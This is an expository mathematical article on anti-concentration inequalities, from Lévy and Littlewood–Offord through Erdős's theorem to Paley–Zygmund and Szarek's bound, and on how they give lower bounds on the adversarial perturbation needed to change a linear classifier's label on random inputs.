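# Anti-concentration inequalities and the size of adversarial perturbations on random inputs

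## From the distribution of a score to the size of a perturbation

An anti-concentration inequality is an upper bound on the probability that a random quantity falls in a short interval. The subject goes back to Paul Lévy, Andrei Kolmogorov and Carl-Gustav Esseen, who studied how widely sums of independent random variables spread (*Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, 2010). An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a different answer. Research on these perturbations is much more recent. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that barely visible changes could alter the decisions of accurate image-recognition networks.

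Many classifiers reduce their input to a single score and compare it with a threshold. If a slight change to the input moves the score across the threshold, the score was already close to it. An anti-concentration inequality limits how often a random input's score falls that close, so it gives a lower bound on how much an adversary must change a typical random input.

### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

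A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input. Here there are two labels, and an input is a vector x of n real numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in an image. The classifier computes a real number f(x), the *score*, and outputs one label if f(x) is above a threshold b and the other if it is not. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs whose score equals b. A *linear classifier* has the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where w is a vector of weights.

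When n = 2, an input is a point in the plane, and the boundary of a linear classifier is a straight line with one label on each side. To change a point's label, an adversary has to push the point over the line. The shortest push is at a right angle to the line. In higher dimensions the boundary is a flat surface, which may curve if the score isn't linear.

The *robustness distance* R(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label of x or brings x onto the decision boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, also count reaching the boundary as a change of label. This convention is harmless, and without it there might be no smallest perturbation, because any perturbation that changes the label could be made slightly smaller and still change it.

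*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) explicitly notes that this definition does not use true labels. R(x) measures how far x is from a different label, whether or not that label is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label therefore has an infinite robustness distance everywhere, though it is useless. A classifier can also be accurate but easy to fool, as in a toy example by Fawzi and colleagues. Each image contains either one vertical line or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels labels every image correctly from this tint alone, ignoring the direction of the line. But an adversary can undo the tint with a perturbation of Euclidean length a√n, where n is the number of pixels. For 25 pixels and a =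 0.02, that length is 0.1, compared with a brightness of about 1 for each pixel of the line.

### How big is a change?

Which change is smallest depends on how we measure size. For p ≥ 1, the *p-norm* of a change δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) is ‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p). For p = 1 this is the total absolute change, for p = 2 the Euclidean length, and in the limit p = ∞ the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. The 0-norm is the number of nonzero coordinates, and it isn't a true norm because doubling δ doesn't double it. The *Hamming distance* between two inputs is the number of coordinates in which they differ, so it is the 0-norm of their difference.

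Take a grey image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and compare two ways to alter it.

| Change | 0-norm | 1-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faint brightening has the largest possible 0-norm and an ∞-norm close to zero. The reverse is true of the single-pixel change, and both changes have the same 2-norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore includes the norm and the permitted radius in its specification of robustness.

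If the inputs are vectors of signs, +1 or −1, a perturbation can only flip signs. Each flip changes one coordinate by 2, so flipping k signs moves the input by k in Hamming distance, 2k in the 1-norm and 2√k in the 2-norm.

### Concentration and anti-concentration

If you toss 10,000 fair coins, the number of heads almost certainly lies between 4,500 and 5,500. This is an example of *concentration*, the tendency of a random quantity with many independent ingredients to stay close to its mean relative to its possible range. The same count also shows *anti-concentration*, because even its most likely value, 5,000, has a probability of only about 0.8%. Krishnapur stresses in the lecture notes *Anti-concentration inequalities* that the difference is one of scale. For n tosses, the natural unit is √n. The count falls in a window around n/2 with probability close to 1 if the window is much longer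 than √n, with roughly constant probability if its length is comparable to √n, and with probability of order 1/√n if its length is constant. Shortening the window further does not reduce that order, because the single value n/2 already has a probability of that order.

The standard measure of anti-concentration is the *Lévy concentration function*, which *Random polytopes obtained by matrices with heavy tailed entries* (2018) writes in the usual form:

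Q(X, t) = the supremum over all real a of P(|X − a| ≤ t).

Q(X, t) is the largest probability that X falls in an interval of half-width t, wherever on the real line the interval is centered. An anti-concentration inequality is an upper bound on Q. When t = 0 the interval is a single point, so Q(X, 0) is the probability of the most likely value.

Krishnapur lists some simple properties of Q that are often used later. Adding a constant to X does not change Q(X, t), and multiplying X by a positive factor λ rescales the window, so Q(λX, t) = Q(X, t/λ). If X and Y are independent, then Q(X + Y, t) is at most the smaller of Q(X, t) and Q(Y, t). To prove this, fix the value of Y. For X + Y to fall in a given window, X must fall in a shifted window of the same width, which has probability at most Q(X, t) whatever the shift. So adding independent terms never makes a sum more concentrated, as measured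 by Q.

Variance alone does not guarantee anti-concentration, which also depends heavily on how the weights are spread over the coordinates. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* gives an example with a weighted sum of n random signs. If two signs have weight 1/√2 and the rest have weight 0, the sum has variance 1 and equals zero with probability 1/2, however large n is. If every sign has weight 1/√n, the variance is still 1, but the most likely value has a probability of only about 0.8/√n.

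### From Q to R

The passage from a bound on Q to a bound on R takes three steps.

Start with a linear classifier, and let the adversary use any real vector δ. To reach the boundary, δ has to change the score by the gap |w·x − b|. Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can achieve: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where q is the *dual exponent* of p, meaning 1/p + 1/q = 1. (The pairs to remember are 2 with 2, and 1 with ∞ in either order.) Some δ always attains equality, so

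R(x) = |w·x − b| / ‖w‖_q.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove this for every p from 1 to ∞ in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) derives the same worst-case change in score in a few lines from the definition of a dual norm.

The best perturbation depends on the norm. In the 2-norm it is −(w·x − b)w/‖w‖₂², a multiple of w, as *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) derives. In the ∞-norm the adversary moves every coordinate that has a nonzero weight by the same amount, each in the direction that brings the score closer to the threshold. In the 1-norm the adversary puts the whole change on a coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value. Suppose a classifier adds up the 10,000 pixels of the grey image and the sum is 50 away from the threshold. Then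 R(x) is 50 in the 1-norm, 0.5 in the 2-norm and 0.005 in the ∞-norm. These figures assume that any real change is allowed. If an input must consist of signs, or brightness must stay between 0 and 1, the adversary has fewer options, so the formula gives a lower bound on R(x).

Most scores aren't linear, and the second step replaces ‖w‖_q with a general speed limit. A score has *Lipschitz constant* L, in a stated norm, if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. A perturbation of size r then moves the score by at most Lr, and it has to move the score by |f(x) − b| to reach the boundary. Hence

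R(x) ≥ |f(x) − b| / L.

For a linear score, the smallest valid L is ‖w‖_q, and the bound is exact. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the version for classifiers with one output per label. The gap between the two largest outputs replaces |f(x) − b|, and the denominator is multiplied by 2^(1−1/p), because a perturbation can lower one output while raising the other.

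This step can greatly weaken the guarantee, because L is the steepest slope *anywhere*. A score that is gentle near typical inputs but steep far from them gets a tiny guarantee that has little to do with its real robustness. For neural networks, the easy bound on L is a product of the norms of the layers, which Luo and colleagues describe as quick to compute and typically loose. The dot-product attention in standard transformers has no finite global L, so any bound of this type needs a restriction on the inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives the same quotient but estimates the constant from gradients sampled near x. The result is tighter but no longer proven, because the constant is estimated from samples.

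Randomness enters only now. Let x be random. If R(x) ≤ r, then |f(x) − b| ≤ Lr, so the score lies in a window of half-width Lr around b, and no such window can catch more than Q allows:

P(R(x) ≤ r) ≤ P(|f(x) − b| ≤ Lr) ≤ Q(f(x), Lr).

Because Q measures the most probable window on the line, the same bound holds for every threshold. The bound also gives a robustness distance for a chosen share of random inputs. If t satisfies Q(f(x), t) ≤ 0.05, then at least 95% of inputs have a robustness distance above t/L.

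The average follows from a standard identity for non-negative random variables. R(x) is the length of the interval from 0 to R(x), which is the integral over r of an indicator equal to 1 while r < R(x) and 0 afterwards. Take expectations on both sides:

E[R(x)] = ∫₀^∞ P(R(x) > r) dr ≥ (1/L) ∫₀^∞ (1 − Q(f(x), t)) dt.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) also analyzes an average distance by integrating its distribution function, but does so to show that robustness is small. If the anti-concentration inequality has the form Q(f(x), t) ≤ Ct, the last integral is at least the area of a triangle with height 1 and base 1/C, and the average robustness distance is at least 1/(2CL). A discrete score, such as a sum of signs, needs a little more care because Q doesn't vanish at t = 0 and a few inputs may lie exactly on the boundary.

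### Gaussian inputs

Let the n coordinates of x be independent standard normal variables, take a linear classifier with b = 0, and measure perturbations in the 2-norm. In this case we can compute the distribution of R(x) exactly. The score w·x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. Dividing its absolute value by ‖w‖₂ gives R(x) = |Z|, where Z is a standard normal variable, so the distribution of R(x) doesn't depend on the weights or the dimension.

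The mean of |Z| is √(2/π), about 0.80. About 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, 68% within 1 and 95% within 2. The bound P(R(x) ≤ r) ≤ Q(w·x, ‖w‖₂r) is an equality here because the most probable window of a given width for a normal variable is centered on its mean, which is also where the threshold is. For the same reason, b = 0 is the worst threshold, because any other increases the average distance to the boundary, though it also splits the labels less evenly.

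This also lets us check how much the triangle estimate loses. The peak of the normal density gives Q(w·x, t) ≤ 0.80t/‖w‖₂, so the formula 1/(2CL) gives 0.63, while the true value is 0.80. Using a crude anti-concentration inequality therefore lowers the answer by about a fifth, which most applications can tolerate.

In the other norms, the distance depends on the weights. With equal weights and n = 10,000, the mean distance is about 80 in the 1-norm and 0.008 in the ∞-norm. If the classifier uses only one coordinate, both figures are 0.80. Spreading the weights therefore makes the classifier more robust to an adversary whose total change is limited, but less robust to one who can change every coordinate by a small amount.

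The squared length of x is a sum of n terms with mean 1, so its length is close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 whatever n is. For n = 10,000, a typical input has length 100, and the average perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.80, less than 1% of the input's length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 coordinates, the figure would be about 0.2%.

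Whether the classifier is hard to fool depends on how the perturbation is measured. Its necessary absolute size stays constant as the dimension n grows, but its size relative to the input is of order 1/√n, which tends to zero. The same theorem can therefore support a reassuring or an alarming conclusion. A better-designed boundary wouldn't settle the matter, because concentration of measure puts an upper bound on the robustness of any classifier on such inputs. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives the flat boundary through the origin as a case where its bound is exact.

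A claim that inputs are "hard to perturb" therefore needs a stated yardstick as well as a stated norm. The length of the input is one candidate, and the distance between inputs of different classes is often more telling. Fawzi and colleagues used the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image with the other label. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1. The average distance between the classes was 0.72, and the average perturbation that changed the classifier's answer was 0.08. By that measure the classifier was fragile: an adversary needed only about a ninth of the change that turns a real four into a real five. (For two independent Gaussian inputs the distance is close to √(2n), so this yardstick gives 1/√n again.)

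### What exactly is random?

Three different probabilities go by the name of robustness to something random, and the literature moves between them freely enough to cause confusion.

In the reduction above, the classifier is fixed and the probability runs over the random input x, so the conclusion holds for most inputs. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) gives a simple example, a classifier that adds up all the values in an n-by-n image with h channels and compares the sum with a fixed threshold. The paper uses an anti-concentration lemma for the binomial distribution to show that, for at least a fraction 1 − 4c of uniformly random images, no change of 1-norm up to cn√h − 2 alters the label. Here n√h is the square root of the number of coordinates, which is the scale on which such a sum typically varies.

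If the input x is fixed and the weights are independent standard normal variables, the score w·x is normal with standard deviation ‖x‖₂. Since ‖w‖₂ is close to √n, R(x) is close to |Z|·‖x‖₂/√n. This is the previous calculation with the roles of w and x exchanged, and the perturbation's size relative to the input is again of order 1/√n. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) obtains the same order for deep networks with random weights. Theorems about random classifiers apply to photographs but have no direct bearing on trained networks, whereas theorems about random inputs apply to trained classifiers, whatever their weights, but have no direct bearing on photographs, which look nothing like random pixels.

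When random noise is added to an input, the input and classifier are both fixed and there is no adversary. Noise of length η in a random direction moves a linear score by roughly η‖w‖₂/√n, because a random direction in n dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w. To carry x over the boundary with reasonable probability, the noise must have length of order √n·R(x). Fawzi and colleagues prove this with explicit constants for linear classifiers. In their toy example with 2,500 pixels, the harmless noise is at least 15 times as long as the adversarial perturbation. On the fours and fives, the noise had length 0.97 and the adversarial perturbation 0.08.

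*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) studies the cases between random noise and a fully adversarial perturbation. The adversary can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of dimension m. The projection of w onto this subspace has about √(m/n) times the length of w, so the necessary perturbation grows by a factor of only about √(n/m). If m is 1% of n, the adversary needs a perturbation ten times as large as the optimal one, which may still be hard to see if the optimal one was invisible.

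Tests with random noise are therefore a poor guide to R(x), since a classifier can pass them easily even when the inputs are very close to the boundary. Franceschi and colleagues rounded the brightness values of photographs to 3 bits each, which visibly distorted the images, and the image classifier VGG-19 still gave most of them the same label.

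## Sums of random signs: Littlewood, Offord and Erdős, 1938 to 1945

With Gaussian inputs, the score of a linear classifier is normally distributed for any weights, which gives the distribution of R(x) directly. Vectors of random signs are harder to handle because the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ takes at most 2ⁿ values, and the weights determine how close together these values are. To use the reduction from Q to R, we need a bound on Q that holds for all weights above some minimum size. The first such bound came from a problem about polynomials.

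### Real roots of random polynomials

In 1938 J. E. Littlewood and A. C. Offord began a series of papers on equations with random coefficients. *On the number of real roots of a random algebraic equation. II* (1939) opens with the question behind the series, which is how many real roots to expect in such an equation of a given degree. In one version, every coefficient is +1 or −1 with equal probability. According to Kac's *On the Average Number of Real Roots of a Random Algebraic Equation* (1943), the 1938 paper gave, without proof, an upper estimate of 25(log n)² + 12 log n for the average number of real roots when there are n ≥ 2,000 coefficients. (All logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.) For a million coefficients the estimate is about 4,900, so almost all the roots are complex. Kac showed that for normally distributed coefficients the true average is close to (2/π) log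 n, or about 9 for a million coefficients.

Anti-concentration applies because the polynomial's value at a fixed point x is a sum of random signs with weights 1, x, x², and so on. If a polynomial has several roots in a short interval, its value stays very close to zero throughout the interval, except for rare choices of the signs. So if the value at a single point is rarely close to zero, a short interval rarely contains several roots.

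Erdős and Offord carried this out in *On the Number of Real Roots of a Random Algebraic Equation* (1956). For x = 1 − 1/m, the first m weights are all at least about 1/e, so a bound for sums whose weights have a minimum size limits the probability that the sum is near zero. They concluded that most equations with random signs as coefficients have about (2/π) log n real roots, where n is now the degree. The 256 equations of degree 8, 1 ± x ± … ± x⁸ = 0, include 58 with no real root, 190 with two and 8 with four. The average is 1.61, and the formula gives 1.32.

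The weights in this problem can be very unequal. For example, at x = 1/2 each weight is half the one before. Littlewood and Offord therefore wanted a bound that assumed only a minimum size for the weights.

### The estimate with a logarithm

Littlewood and Offord published an anti-concentration inequality in *On the number of real roots of a random algebraic equation (III)* (1943). Let ε₁, …, εₙ be independent random signs and let a₁, …, aₙ be real weights with |aᵢ| ≥ 1 for every i. The sum S = a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ falls in any given open interval of length 2 with probability at most c·log n/√n, where c is a constant. Their version allowed complex weights and used a circle in place of the interval. The weights need a minimum size because, if they all equal 1/n, the sum always lies between −1 and 1. Finding the best possible bound of this kind became known as the *Littlewood–Offord problem*.

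Krishnapur explains where the logarithm came from by sketching the original strategy, which starts with two extreme cases. If the largest weight is at most twice the smallest, the sum is close to normal, and the Berry–Esseen theorem, a central limit theorem with an explicit error term, gives a bound of order 1/√n. If each weight is at least twice the one before, any two of the 2ⁿ possible sums differ by at least 2. A half-open interval of length 2 then contains at most one of them, so the sum lands in it with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

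For general weights, sort them by size and pick a subsequence of m weights, starting with the smallest and each time taking the next one that is at least twice the last one picked. If m ≥ log₂ n, the picked terms alone give a bound of 2⁻ᵐ ≤ 1/n, and adding the other independent terms cannot make the sum more concentrated. If m < log₂ n, the picked weights divide the sorted list into fewer than log₂ n blocks, and the weights within each block agree to within a factor of 2. Some block contains more than n/log₂ n weights, and applying the first extreme case to it gives a bound of order √(log n)/√n. Littlewood and Offord had a factor of log n instead of √(log n) because they used a weaker precursor of the Berry–Esseen theorem, due to Lyapunov.

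This loss was tolerable for counting roots, but it would make a robustness guarantee much weaker, because the guaranteed number of flips shrinks by the same factor, about 9 for n = 10,000.

### Erdős's theorem and its proof

Erdős (1945), in *On a Lemma of Littlewood and Offord*, removed the logarithm and found the exact constant in a paper of five pages. Write C(n, k) for the number of k-element subsets of an n-element set, and let

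p(n) = C(n, ⌊n/2⌋)/2ⁿ,

which is close to √(2/(πn)), or about 0.80/√n. If |aᵢ| ≥ 1 for every i, then S falls in any given half-open interval of length 2 with probability at most p(n).

For the proof, we may assume that every aᵢ is positive, because replacing aᵢ by −aᵢ does not change the distribution of aᵢεᵢ. We describe each choice of signs by the set A of indices i for which εᵢ = +1. If A is a proper subset of B, we get from A's signs to B's by changing at least one minus sign to plus and leaving the rest alone. Each change raises the sum by 2aᵢ ≥ 2, so B's sum is larger than A's by at least 2, and a half-open interval of length 2 cannot contain both.

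So the sets whose sums fall in the interval form a family in which no set contains another. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that such a family of subsets of an n-element set has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) members. Each choice of signs has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the bound follows.

Sperner's theorem has a short proof, which Krishnapur phrases as a random walk. The walk starts at the empty set and adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time in a random order, so it passes through exactly one set of each size from 0 to n. By symmetry, it is equally likely to pass through any of the C(n, k) sets of size k, so it passes through a given one with probability 1/C(n, k). This is at least 1/C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), because the middle binomial coefficient is the largest. Any two sets on the walk are nested, so the walk passes through at most one member of our family, and the members' probabilities therefore add to at most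 1. Since each is at least 1/C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), the family has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) members.

The whole argument uses no calculus or normal approximation, and the only fact it uses about the weights is their minimum size.

Equal weights attain the bound, so improving it requires further assumptions about the weights. If n is even and every aᵢ is 1, the sum takes only even values, and 0 is the only one in the interval from −1 to 1. The sum equals 0 with probability exactly p(n), which is 0.0796 for n = 100. The bound also requires the interval to be half-open, because with a single weight of 1, the sum lies in the closed interval from −1 to 1 with probability 1, while p(1) is 1/2.

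Longer intervals need only a little more work. A closed interval of half-width t fits inside ⌊t⌋ + 1 adjoining half-open intervals of length 2, so in the notation of the Lévy concentration function

Q(S, t) ≤ (⌊t⌋ + 1)·p(n).

Erdős also proved a sharper version, in which the probability that the sum lies in an open interval of length 2r is at most the sum of the r largest binomial coefficients divided by 2ⁿ. The random walk argument proves this too. The sums for r + 1 nested sets span at least 2r, so they cannot all lie in the interval. The walk therefore meets at most r members of the family, and the probabilities of meeting each member add up to at most r. All the sets of any one size together contribute exactly 1 to this total, so the largest possible family consists of all the sets of the r most numerous sizes.

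For complex weights, Erdős derived a bound of the right order of magnitude from the real case. After a rotation if necessary, at least half of the weights have a real part of at least 1/2 in absolute value, and the real theorem applies to those real parts once the signs of the other weights are fixed. He conjectured that the exact bound p(n) also holds for vectors of length at least 1 and a sphere of radius 1, but he could not prove even that the probability tends to zero. Nguyen and Vu (2013), in *Small ball probability, Inverse theorems, and applications*, report that Katona and Kleitman proved the planar case and that Kleitman later extended it to every dimension.

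### Where the central limit theorem fails

A normal approximation suggests a bound of the same size as Erdős's. When every weight is 1, the sum has standard deviation √n, and the matching normal density peaks at about 0.40/√n. Multiplying by the interval's length of 2 gives 0.80/√n. But Nguyen and Vu stress that the central limit theorem can fail when the weights are arbitrary, and Berry–Esseen bounds then do not apply.

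With 100 weights of 1 and a single weight of 1,000, the distribution of the sum has two humps, around −1,000 and 1,000, with nothing in between, so it doesn't resemble any normal distribution. The most likely values are −1,000 and 1,000, each with probability 0.0398. Erdős's bound, p(101) = 0.0788, is still within a factor of two of that probability.

In other cases the bound is far larger than the true probability. With weights 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹, the sum is equally likely to be any odd number between −2ⁿ and 2ⁿ, so every half-open interval of length 2 has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. The bound p(n) is the right size only when the weights are equal or nearly so.

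### How many signs must an adversary flip?

Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions, Hyperplane Arrangements, and Random Tensors*, trace the linear classifier on sign vectors to the simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in the 1940s. Let x be a random sign vector, let the score be w·x with threshold b, and suppose 1 ≤ |wᵢ| ≤ M for every i. The adversary can only flip signs, so we measure R(x) in Hamming distance.

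Flipping the i-th sign changes the score by 2|wᵢ|, so k flips change it by at most 2kM. With 2kM in place of Lr, the reduction from Q to R gives

P(R(x) ≤ k) ≤ Q(w·x, 2kM) ≤ (⌊2kM⌋ + 1)·C(n, ⌊n/2⌋)/2ⁿ.

For n = 10,000, M = 1 and k = 10, there are 21 intervals and p(n) is 0.00798, so the right-hand side is about 0.17. At least 83% of inputs therefore need more than 10 flips, whatever the threshold and however the adversary chooses the flips.

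In this example the bound is almost exact. With M = 1 all weights are +1 or −1, and for b = 0 an input has R(x) ≤ 10 exactly when its score is one of the 21 even numbers from −20 to 20. The total probability of these values is 0.166, the same as the bound from Erdős's sharper theorem, while the simple formula gives 0.168.

When k = 0, the share of inputs that lie exactly on the boundary is at most p(n), or 0.8% in this example. Baldi and Vershynin improve this bound slightly when b is not zero, though the gain is negligible for large n. By symmetry, the sum is as likely to equal b as it is to equal b times an extra random sign. Moving that term to the other side gives a sum with n + 1 weights that must equal zero, so the probability is at most p(n + 1).

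The guaranteed numbers are smaller if we want them to hold for 95% of inputs. With M = 1, the formula guarantees that at least 95% of inputs need more than 2 flips when n = 10,000, and more than 30 when n = 1,000,000. For a fixed share of inputs, the guaranteed number of flips grows like √n/M, so multiplying n by 100 multiplies it by roughly 10.

Since R(x) is a whole number, its mean is the sum of P(R(x) > k) over k = 0, 1, 2, …, and each term is at least 1 − (2kM + 1)·p(n). Summing the bounds that are positive gives a mean of at least about 1/(4M·p(n)), or 0.31√n/M, when n is large compared with M². For M = 1 and n = 10,000, this lower bound is about 31 flips.

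### Majority vote, calculated exactly

With equal weights and b = 0, the classifier outputs whichever sign occurs more often in the input. This is majority vote, and we can compute its average robustness distance without any inequality. (Among all classifiers that give each label to half the inputs, it is also the hardest to fool.)

Let n be odd, so that there are no ties, and let S be the sum of the signs. The majority leads by |S| votes, so the adversary has to flip R(x) = (|S| + 1)/2 votes to change the outcome. The mean of R(x) is therefore (E|S| + 1)/2.

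To find E|S|, write |S| as S times its own sign. This is the sum over all voters i of xᵢ·sign(S), and every voter contributes the same amount on average, so it is enough to look at one. If the other n − 1 votes are not tied, their lead is at least 2 and this voter cannot affect the outcome. The vote is then as likely to agree with the outcome as to disagree, and the average contribution is zero. If the others are tied, this voter decides, and the contribution is exactly 1. The average contribution is thus the probability of a tie among n − 1 voters, which is p(n − 1), and

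E|S| = n·p(n − 1).

For 101 bits, the tie probability is 0.0796, the value given above for n = 100. Hence E|S| = 101 × 0.0796 = 8.04, and the average number of flips is (8.04 + 1)/2, or about 4.5. The general lower bound, again computed by summing only the positive terms, is about 3.2 here. The number of flips varies considerably between inputs. About 16% of inputs have a lead of one vote, and a single flip changes their label.

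As n grows, n·p(n − 1) approaches √(2n/π), so the average robustness distance grows as √(n/(2π)), or 0.40√n. In *Resilience for the Littlewood–Offord Problem*, Bandeira, Ferber and Kwan (2018) study how many flips it takes to hit one exact score. They find the same order for equal weights and even n, where |S|/2 flips bring the sum to zero. Erdős's theorem gives a lower bound of 0.31√n, which is about a fifth below the true mean. The triangle estimate for Gaussian inputs is too low by the same fraction.

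For 10,000 bits, an adversary needs about 40 flips on average to change the majority vote. Two random inputs of this length differ in about 5,000 places, so the adversary flips less than 1% as many bits as separate two typical inputs. Forty flips have a Euclidean length of 2√40, or about 12.6, whereas an adversary who can change each coordinate by any real amount can reach the boundary with an average length of only 0.80.

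### Why the weights need a cap

Erdős's theorem needs only a lower limit on the weights. We used the upper limit M to get from the score to the number of flips, and without it the conclusion is false. Suppose b = 0 and one weight is larger in absolute value than the absolute values of all the others combined. Its coordinate alone decides the label, so flipping that coordinate always changes the label, and R(x) = 1 for every input, however large n is.

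With 9,999 weights of 1 and one weight of 10,000, the score is typically about 10,000 away from the threshold, compared with an average of 80 for majority vote on 10,000 bits. The lopsided classifier therefore has far better anti-concentration around the threshold, yet it is as fragile as a two-label classifier can be without having inputs on the boundary. How well a gap protects an input depends on its size relative to the largest step the adversary can take, and here flipping the bit with the large weight moves the score by 20,000, which always changes the label.

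A much smaller imbalance also weakens the protection. Suppose one coordinate has a weight of 50 and the other 9,999 each have a weight of 1. Flipping the heavy coordinate changes the label whenever the lead among the other votes is less than 50, which happens for about 38% of inputs. Including the few inputs for which flipping an ordinary coordinate is enough, one flip can change the label for about 39% of inputs, compared with 2.4% for majority vote. The bound with M = 50 and k = 1 is 81%, about twice the actual figure, but it correctly indicates that most of the protection may be gone.

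When only a few weights are large, we can replace kM by the sum of the k largest absolute weights, since k flips move the score by at most twice that sum. We can also choose the unit for the weights, because multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. The lower limit need not apply to every coordinate. Weights below the unit contribute independent terms, which never make the score more concentrated, so the bound still holds if we replace n by the number of weights that reach the unit.

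If the weights are 1, 2, 3, …, 10,000 and the unit is 1, then M is 10,000 and the bound is useless even for a single flip. If the unit is 5,000, then M is 2, and 5,001 of the weights are at least that large. For k = 10 the formula gives 41 × 0.0113, or about 0.46, so at least 54% of inputs need more than 10 flips. For a classifier that gives appreciable weight to only 400 of its 10,000 coordinates, n is only 400. Even if those 400 weights are equal and the rest are zero, the bound guarantees only that at least 16% of inputs need more than 10 flips.

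## Sums of general independent variables, 1932 to 1977

Erdős's theorem covers sums of random signs whose weights all have at least a minimum size. Most inputs aren't made of signs, and a trained classifier may have weights of every size down to zero. Several inequalities published between 1932 and 1977 relax these conditions. They differ in what they assume about the coordinates and in whether they control the average distance to the boundary or the share of inputs close to it.

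From here on, the adversary may change every coordinate by any real amount, and we measure the change in the 2-norm. We scale the weights and the threshold so that ‖w‖₂ = 1, which reduces the dual-norm formula to R(x) = |w·x − b|. S denotes the score w·x, and m denotes the largest absolute weight. Unless we name another distribution, x is a vector of random signs, so S has mean 0 and variance 1.

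### A bound from two moments

Raymond Paley and Antoni Zygmund published their inequality in 1932. If Z is a non-negative random variable with a positive mean and a finite second moment, and θ lies between 0 and 1, then

P(Z > θE[Z]) ≥ (1 − θ)² E[Z]² / E[Z²].

The proof splits the mean of Z into two parts. Values up to θE[Z] contribute at most θE[Z], so the larger values contribute at least (1 − θ)E[Z]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they also contribute at most √(E[Z²]·P(Z > θE[Z])). Comparing the two bounds and squaring gives the result.

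For robustness, take Z = S², which has mean 1. When we expand S⁴, a product of signs averages to zero unless every sign occurs an even number of times, and the surviving terms give E[S⁴] = 3 − 2Σwᵢ⁴, which is less than 3. With θ = t² and b = 0 we get

P(R(x) > t) ≥ (1 − t²)²/3 for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

The same bound holds for every other threshold, because (S − b)² has mean 1 + b² and second moment at most 3 + 6b² + b⁴, which is at most 3(1 + b²)².

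So at least 18% of inputs are more than 0.5 away from the boundary, whatever the weights. The same argument works for other independent coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment at most κ. For b = 0, we just replace the 3 with max(3, κ). But the right-hand side never exceeds 1/3, so this calculation can't show that most inputs are far from the boundary.

### The average distance

Integrating the last bound over t from 0 to 1 shows that the average distance is at least 8/45, or about 0.18. The true minimum is about four times as large. Aleksandr Khinchin proved in 1923 that E|S| is at least some fixed fraction of ‖w‖₂ for every weighted sum of random signs. Littlewood conjectured in 1930 that the best fraction is 1/√2, and Stanisław Szarek proved this in his master's thesis, published in 1976:

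E|w·x| ≥ ‖w‖₂/√2.

Szarek's proof was a delicate induction. *Szarek and Ball made simple* (Tang and Tkocz, 2026) gives a proof that compares the first and third absolute moments of S and is short enough to include here in full.

Let f(s) = s|s|, whose derivative is 2|s|. If ε is a random sign and U is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, then for any real numbers s and a

E[ε f(s + aε)] = (f(s + a) − f(s − a))/2 = a·E[2|s + aU|],

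because the difference between two values of f is the integral of its derivative. Apply this to each sign in S in turn, multiply by its weight and add up. The left-hand sides add up to E[S·f(S)] = E|S|³, so

E|S|³ = 2 Σ wₖ² E|S⁽ᵏ⁾|,

where S⁽ᵏ⁾ is S with its k-th sign replaced by a uniform variable on the interval from −1 to 1. The absolute value is a convex function, so its average over an interval is at most the average of its values at the two ends. Hence E|S⁽ᵏ⁾| ≤ E|S|, and since the squared weights add up to 1, E|S|³ ≤ 2E|S|. Finally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

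1 = E[S²] ≤ √(E|S|·E|S|³) ≤ √2·E|S|.

This is already a theorem about robustness when b = 0. For other thresholds, S and −S have the same distribution, so |S − b| and |S + b| have the same mean. By convexity |S − b| + |S + b| ≥ 2|S|, and therefore E|S − b| ≥ E|S|. So for every w of length 1 and every b,

E[R(x)] ≥ 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

The extra-sign argument that Baldi and Vershynin used for inputs lying exactly on the boundary also bounds the mean of |S − b|. If ε₀ is another independent random sign, then |S − b| has the same distribution as |S + bε₀|. The sum S + bε₀ has n + 1 weighted signs, and its weight vector has length √(1 + b²), so the mean of its absolute value is at least √((1 + b²)/2). This mean is also at most the root mean square, √(1 + b²). So for a random sign vector, we know the average distance to any flat boundary to within a factor of √2, without looking at the individual weights.

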